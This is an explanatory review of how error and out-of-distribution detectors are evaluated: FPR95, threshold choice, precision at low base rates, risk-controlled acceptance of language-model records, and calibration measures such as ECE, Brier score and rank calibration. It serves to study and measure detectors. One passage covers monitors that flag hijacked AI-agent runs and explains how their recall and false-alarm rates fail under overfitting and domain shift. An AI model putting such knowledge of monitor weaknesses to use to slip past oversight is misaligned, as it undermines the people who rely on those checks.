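FPR at 95% recall, often written FPR95, has two versions that differ in which class counts as positive. The metric is popular in out-of-distribution detection, where a detector has to spot inputs unlike those the model learned from. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unusual inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) do the same. Other researchers treat the unusual inputs as positive, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so.

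The two versions can rank detectors in opposite orders. For the two classifiers that Richardson and colleagues used to test partial AUROC, both with an AUROC of 0.80, the values are:

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of errors | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Errors accepted when the detector accepts 95% of correct outputs | 0.53 | 0.81 |

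Lower is better in both rows. A user who must catch nearly every error should prefer the second classifier, and one who can tolerate only a few false alarms should prefer the first.

The 2017 paper also reports a "detection error" of 0.5 · (1 − TPR) + 0.5 · FPR, which is the overall error rate only if half of the inputs are positives.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

An evaluator who chooses the threshold on the test set will tend to overrate the detector. Suppose the threshold is just above the highest score among 825 negatives. The measured FPR is then zero, and the measured precision is 100% at every base rate. But a new negative of the same kind has a 1 in 826 chance of scoring higher than all of them. With an FPR of 1/826 and a recall of 0.77, precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 39%.

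*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this among ten common pitfalls in security research and recommends choosing thresholds on a validation set separate from the test set.

Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold at the score that 80% of the hijacked training runs reached. On the test set, recall was 0.771 for the logistic regression and 0.682 for the GRU. With 831 hijacked runs, the standard error is about 0.014, so chance can't explain how far the GRU fell below 0.80. A likely reason is overfitting, since flexible models often give higher scores to their training examples than to new ones. Overfitting may not be the only reason, because AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on these runs, also fell below 0.80, with a recall of 0.769 at a threshold chosen the same way.

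The GRU has the best AUROC in the first table but misses the most hijacked runs, which is possible because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Its precision of 0.238 is also higher than it would be at the intended 80% recall, since a lower threshold would raise more false alerts. Setting the threshold on validation data that the GRU had not learned from would probably bring its recall closer to 80%.

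Even a carefully chosen threshold may fail on a different kind of task. The test data cover five domains, including banking and medicine. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the logistic regression on four domains and tested it on the fifth, its FPR was between 0.50 and 0.72. With an FPR that high and a base rate of 2%, precision can't exceed 4%, even if the detector finds every hijacked run. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check the threshold on their own data before relying on the alerts.

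### The RARE25 challenge

In medicine, the organisers of the RARE25 challenge built the expected base rate into their evaluation. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Eleven teams submitted systems that look for neoplasia, an abnormal growth that can be early cancer, in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a changed lining of the lower gullet. Few such images from routine check-ups show neoplasia.

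The hidden test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a base rate of 12%. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers kept all the normal images and drew a random sample of about 232 with neoplasia, which gave 100 normal images for each one with neoplasia. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the median. Their main metric was precision at 90% recall, because a screening system has to find most of the lesions.

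The winning team, IMSY, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set. Its precision at 90% recall was 0.320 on that set and 0.035 at 100 to 1, or about 28 false alarms for each image with neoplasia that it flagged. No team's precision reached 4% at 100 to 1. By the conversion formula, a precision of 0.320 at a base rate of 12% implies an FPR of 0.27 and a precision of 0.033 at 100 to 1, close to IMSY's 0.035.

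The same conversion explains much of the gap between teams' expected and actual results. In cross-validation on the public training images, where 5% showed neoplasia, team AJLG_ETRI had a mean precision of 0.25 at 90% recall. With 100 images without neoplasia for every image with it, that corresponds to a precision of about 0.06, before any loss from new hospitals or patients.

Precision on the full test set also needs to be compared with its chance level, 0.12. Jaspers and colleagues report that the winner's precision was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth team's precision was therefore about 0.14, hardly better than flagging images at random.

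The winner by AUPRC depended on the base rate. IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, 0.822, but team UT had the highest median AUPRC, 0.532, at 100 normal images per lesion. Each system's scores for the images were the same in both evaluations. At 100 to 1, each normal image ranked above a lesion counts about 14 times as much relative to the lesions, so AUPRC depends more on the top of the ranking. A system with an AUPRC of 0.532 could still have a precision below 4% at 90% recall if it ranks the obvious lesions first and leaves the subtle ones among thousands of normal images.

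However, a hospital can't count on the reported recall, because finding the threshold that gives exactly 90% recall requires the labels of the test images. The metric measures how good the ranking is at 90% recall, not whether a team could have set the threshold in advance.

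## Accepting records under an error target: what calibration adds to ranking

A team that accepts outputs without reviewing them, as the hospital does, needs a threshold that keeps the error rate among those outputs below some limit. It has to set that threshold without their labels.

*DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on company records. Financial institutions buy histories of corporate events from data vendors, and a language model with web search could check these histories against public sources. The benchmark covers delistings, in which a company's shares leave a stock exchange. For each of 1,200 listings, a model must decide whether a formal delisting announcement had been made by the end of 2020 and, if so, give its date and a broad reason. A third of the listings are positives, with an announcement by that date. Another third had one only later, and the rest were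 still listed in August 2026.

A positive record counts as correct only if the decision, the exact date and the reason are all right, while a negative record needs only a correct "no". By this standard, about 22% of the records from Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, were wrong, and nearly all of those were positives.

Yao and colleagues trained a risk model for each language model on 600 records. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether a record is wrong from signals such as the model's stated confidence, the number of citations and the length of the answer. On 300 other records, they found the highest risk threshold at which at most 5% of the accepted records were wrong. They then applied it unchanged to 300 test records and sent everything above it to review. The error counts below follow from the reported percentages:

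| Model | Records accepted | Errors among them | Positives accepted (of 95) | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 177 (59.0%) | 12 (6.8%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 218 (72.7%) | 8 (3.7%) | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 197 (65.7%) | 5 (2.5%) | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 106 (35.3%) | 3 (2.8%) | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 (27.7%) | 1 (1.2%) | 2 | 1 (50%) |

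Four of the five systems met the 5% target, but 28 of the 29 accepted errors were positives. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the risk model accepted 200 of the 205 negatives with no errors, which kept the overall error rate below 5% even though eight of the 18 accepted positives were wrong. Depending on the model, 44% to 71% of accepted positives were wrong, although some of these percentages come from only two or three records.

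### An average target when positives are rare

In a real database, far fewer than a third of listings would be positives. If 2% were, and the error rates for positives and negatives stayed the same, about 1.6% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's records would be wrong before any review. A team could accept every record and meet the 5% target, even though about 64% of the positive records would be wrong. Using the risk model and its threshold would reduce the overall error rate to about 0.2%, but 44% of the accepted positives would still be wrong.

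The review load would also be lower in a database with 2% positives. The risk model sent 81% of positives and 2.4% of negatives to review, which was 27.3% of the test set but would be only about 4% of such a database. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 27.3% as a forecast. They recommend limiting both the review load and the error rate of accepted records, and requiring a minimum recall for positives so that a team can't reduce its workload by missing delistings.

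They also suggest accepting low-risk negatives automatically and checking every record in which the model reports a delisting. That would catch wrong dates and reasons, but not the delistings that the model misses (about 7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash), because those records look like negatives.

### Measured and guaranteed error rates

GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate of 6.8% may be partly bad luck. If the true error rate at its threshold were 5%, 12 or more errors among 177 records would occur about one time in six. But the method is also somewhat optimistic, because choosing the highest threshold that passes on one sample tends to pick one for which that sample happened to contain few errors. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash's eight errors among 218 records don't prove that its true rate is below 5%, since the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 6.5%.

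Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows what one gives up for a statistical guarantee. The study uses an image classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati counted the errors among the accepted images in a labelled sample and computed a Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. The study covered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so Gogulapati made each bound strict enough for all 315 to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Among the thresholds with a bound of at most 5%, Gogulapati chose the one that accepted the most images.

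With 1,000 labelled images and the entropy of the classifier's output as the risk score, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images, of which 15 were errors. The observed error rate was 1.8%, and the bound was 4.0%. On the test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8%, of which 2.05% were errors. With only 250 labelled images, the share accepted fell to 70.8%.

Small samples are such a handicap because a threshold must accept at least 171 labelled images to pass this test, even if it lets through no errors. If Gogulapati had tested only one threshold, 59 would have been enough. The guarantee also holds only for new images from the same source as the labelled ones, and only for the accepted images as a whole. A similar bound for the delisting records could therefore hold even if most accepted positives were wrong.

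### From risk scores to probabilities

These thresholds don't require the risk scores to be probabilities, because a team needs only a ranking and a labelled sample to meet one error target. With calibrated probabilities, outputs given an error probability of 0.10 are wrong 10% of the time, and the same holds at every other value. The average probability among accepted outputs is then a forecast of their error rate, so a team can change its target without labelling another sample. It can also compare the probability for a single output with the cost of checking it.

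The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) computes it by sorting outputs into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) · |observed error rate − mean stated probability|

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated error probability and y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. Lower is better for both measures. Always predicting the base rate gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), so the Brier skill score uses that as its zero point:

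skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative skill means that predicting the base rate every time would be better.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are errors. A detector gives 9,000 outputs an error probability of 0.01, and 90 of them are wrong. It gives 900 outputs 0.05, and 45 are wrong. It gives the last 100 outputs 0.65, and 65 are wrong. This detector is perfectly calibrated. A second detector reports the square roots of these probabilities, which are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.81. A third gives every output 0.02.

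| | Calibrated detector | Square roots | Always 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0155 | 0.0257 | 0.0196 |
| Brier skill score | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0 |

Taking square roots does not change AUROC, because it preserves the order of the scores. But a team that accepts every output with a predicted error probability below 5% would accept 9,000 outputs from the first detector and none from the second.

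### Low calibration errors without any skill

The third detector can't distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, even though its ECE is perfect and its Brier score looks excellent. The Brier score is low only because errors are rare. At a base rate of 50%, always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.25.

*MIRROR* (2026) gives a real example from radiology, where the positives are findings on chest X-rays instead of errors. Averaged over 14 findings, a neural network had a Brier score of 0.045 and an ECE of 0.018. Predicting each finding's prevalence for every X-ray would have given a Brier score of 0.0472, so the network's score was only about 4% better. The network missed every case of 11 of the 14 findings.

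Computing the Brier score separately for each class can expose this. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) attributes this stratified version to Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that estimated probabilities can be too low for the rare class even when overall calibration looks good. In the example above, always predicting 0.02 scores 0.96 on the errors and 0.0004 on the correct outputs. The calibrated detector scores 0.68 and 0.002. The detector with the square roots does even better on the errors, with 0.51, but only because its probabilities are all higher. The score for errors is therefore useful only alongside the score for correct outputs.

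Binning also hides problems when errors are rare. The calibrated detector puts 9,900 of its 10,000 outputs in the lowest bin, so the 100 riskiest outputs carry only 1% of the weight in the ECE. If 30 of those 100 were wrong instead of 65, the ECE would be only 0.0035, although reviewers would find fewer than half of the errors they expected.

Bins with equal numbers of outputs give the riskiest outputs more weight, but each bin may contain very few errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 outputs in ten bins of 100, and every output has a true error probability close to 2%. Each bin will contain two errors on average, but often one or three. Even if all the stated probabilities were right, the measured ECE would average about 0.011, more than half the base rate. The chance differences don't cancel because ECE adds up their absolute values.

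### When ranking and calibration disagree

ShiftGuard includes two scores that show such a disagreement on real images. Both are logistic regressions that estimate the chance of an error. One uses the highest softmax probability and the entropy of the classifier's output. The other also uses the distance between the image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class.

| | Two signals | Three signals |
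|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| ECE | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Brier score | 0.0533 | 0.0535 |
| Errors among the 5,000 safest images | 8 | 34 |
| Errors among the 8,000 safest images | 99 | 171 |

Adding the distance made the ranking clearly worse but slightly improved the ECE. Gogulapati doesn't read much into the ECE difference, because some bins contain few images and all results come from one training run. The Brier scores are almost equal, and both correspond to a skill of about 0.19.

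The Brier score probably misses the difference because much of it is among images with low error probabilities. An error with a stated probability of 0.01 adds 0.98 to the sum of squared differences, and one with 0.05 adds 0.90, so their order hardly affects the Brier score. But it strongly affects how many images can be accepted. With 500 labelled images and the 5% limit, the two-signal score accepted 80.6% of test images and the three-signal score 67.7%.

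Despite its name, ShiftGuard has no test with changed inputs. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does, for models that estimate whether a security guardrail (a filter that screens a language model's inputs or outputs) made the right decision. On 13 datasets that these models hadn't seen in training, their AUROC stayed high, but even the best average ECE was 0.206. Their stated confidence was therefore off by about 20 percentage points on average. A team could still use the ranking to decide what to check first, but a stated error probability of 5% would mean little. (The mean AUROC leaves out datasets where the guardrail was always right or always wrong.)

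Rankings can also get worse on new inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that accept their most confident predictions, including on tissue images from a different hospital. The order of acceptance fell further short of perfect as the inputs moved further from the training data. The study also tried temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic. On CIFAR-100, this improved ECE substantially but didn't bring the order of acceptance closer to perfect.

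### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, a short formula restores calibration. As with flagged outputs, the odds that an output with a given score is wrong are the odds before anyone sees the score times a ratio, here how much more often errors get that score than correct outputs do. Only the odds before the score depend on the base rate. For a detector trained at a base rate of π and used at π₀, the correction is therefore

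new odds = stated odds · (π₀ / (1 − π₀)) / (π / (1 − π))

With balanced training data, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, the odds before the score are 1 to 49, so the new odds are 4/49, or a probability of about 0.075. Other scores change as follows:

| Stated probability, balanced training data | Corrected for a 2% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
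| 0.99 | 0.67 |

Only outputs with scores above 0.98 are more likely to be wrong than right. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, but the probabilities are inaccurate without it, even if an evaluator has re-weighted the test set.

Developers often create this problem by removing examples of the common class before training. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* notes that this distorts the probabilities and requires an explicit correction. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tests two corrections: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Both must be fitted to labelled examples that the detector didn't see in training.

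The odds formula assumes that the stated probabilities were calibrated for the training mix and that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The delisting records show how the second assumption can fail. Suppose a risk model has correctly learned that positive records from Gemini 3.6 Flash have a 64% chance of being wrong. If positives fall from a third of listings to 2%, the overall error rate falls from about 22% to 1.6%, and the formula lowers the 64% to about 10%. But exact dates don't become easier to find when delistings are rare, so the true chance would still be about 64%.

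The formula goes wrong here because the mix of correct records has changed. Correct positives, which get the same high risk score as wrong ones, make up about 15% of correct records in the benchmark but less than 1% in the database. Yao and colleagues likewise warn that matching the share of delistings isn't enough, because the chance of an error also depends on the market, the language and how accessible the sources are. They recommend calibrating on a representative sample from the institution. If a team knows only how common each kind of record is, it can weight the benchmark records to match, then check the result on new cases.

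### Rank calibration

Many detectors produce scores that aren't probabilities. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, for example, so ECE doesn't apply to it directly. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proposes a weaker requirement, rank calibration, under which outputs with lower uncertainty must be better on average. It proves that when outputs are either right or wrong, a score that meets this requirement can be turned into calibrated probabilities without changing the ranking.

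Rank calibration also works with graded quality, so it doesn't need a cut-off for what counts as a correct answer. The choice of cut-off can change which detector looks best. *Uncertainty in Language Models* used ROUGE-L to score GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. −log p had a lower AUROC than the other uncertainty scores when the ROUGE-L cut-off for a correct answer was below 0.2, and the highest AUROC when it was above 0.8.

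To compute the rank-calibration error (RCE), an evaluator sorts outputs by uncertainty and splits them into groups of equal size. For each group, the evaluator calculates the share of other groups with uncertainty at least as low and the share with average quality at least as high. RCE is the average absolute difference between these two shares. It is 0 if quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. With ten groups, an uncertainty score unrelated to quality has an RCE of about 0.37 on average.

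Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, report RCE next to AUROC for 46 uncertainty scores, on four tasks and three language models. The two metrics can disagree strongly:

| Task | Score | AUROC | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers, Mistral 7B | AlignScore, comparing the answer with the reference | 0.91 | 0.19 |
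| Short factual answers, Mistral 7B | Disagreement in meaning between ten answers (kernel language entropy) | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Long answers, mean of three models | Contradictions between ten answers (DegMat) | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The last row can have both a low AUROC and a low RCE because RCE measures how steadily error rates rise with risk, not how much they rise. If the error rates of ten groups rose from 10% to 19% in steps of one point, RCE would be 0, but AUROC would be only about 0.57. A team could trust that riskier groups contained more errors, but reviewing the riskiest tenth would find only 13% of all the errors.

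The high RCE in the first row probably comes from how RCE treats ties. Mistral got 269 of the 1,955 short answers right. A perfect ranking would put all 269 in the two safest groups, leaving only errors in the other eight. Those eight groups would have the same average quality but different uncertainty, which RCE counts as a mismatch. The formula in *Uncertainty in Language Models* would give this perfect ranking an RCE of 0.31.

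Rare errors cause the same problem at the other end of the ranking. At a base rate of 2%, a perfect ranking puts every error in the riskiest group and none in the other nine, which gives an RCE of 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.37 expected from a useless score. When outputs are labeled right or wrong, RCE clearly depends on the error rate, although *Uncertainty in Language Models* lists as an advantage that RCE isn't directly tied to how well the language model performs.

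Small classes also make the order of the groups unreliable. In a task where models should decline to describe things that don't exist, Llama 2 7B declined in only 72 of 2,000 responses, or about seven per group, so a few responses could change the order. Graded quality scores leave fewer ties, so RCE seems better suited to long answers, which Agnimo and colleagues scored between 0 and 1 by how many of their claims had support.
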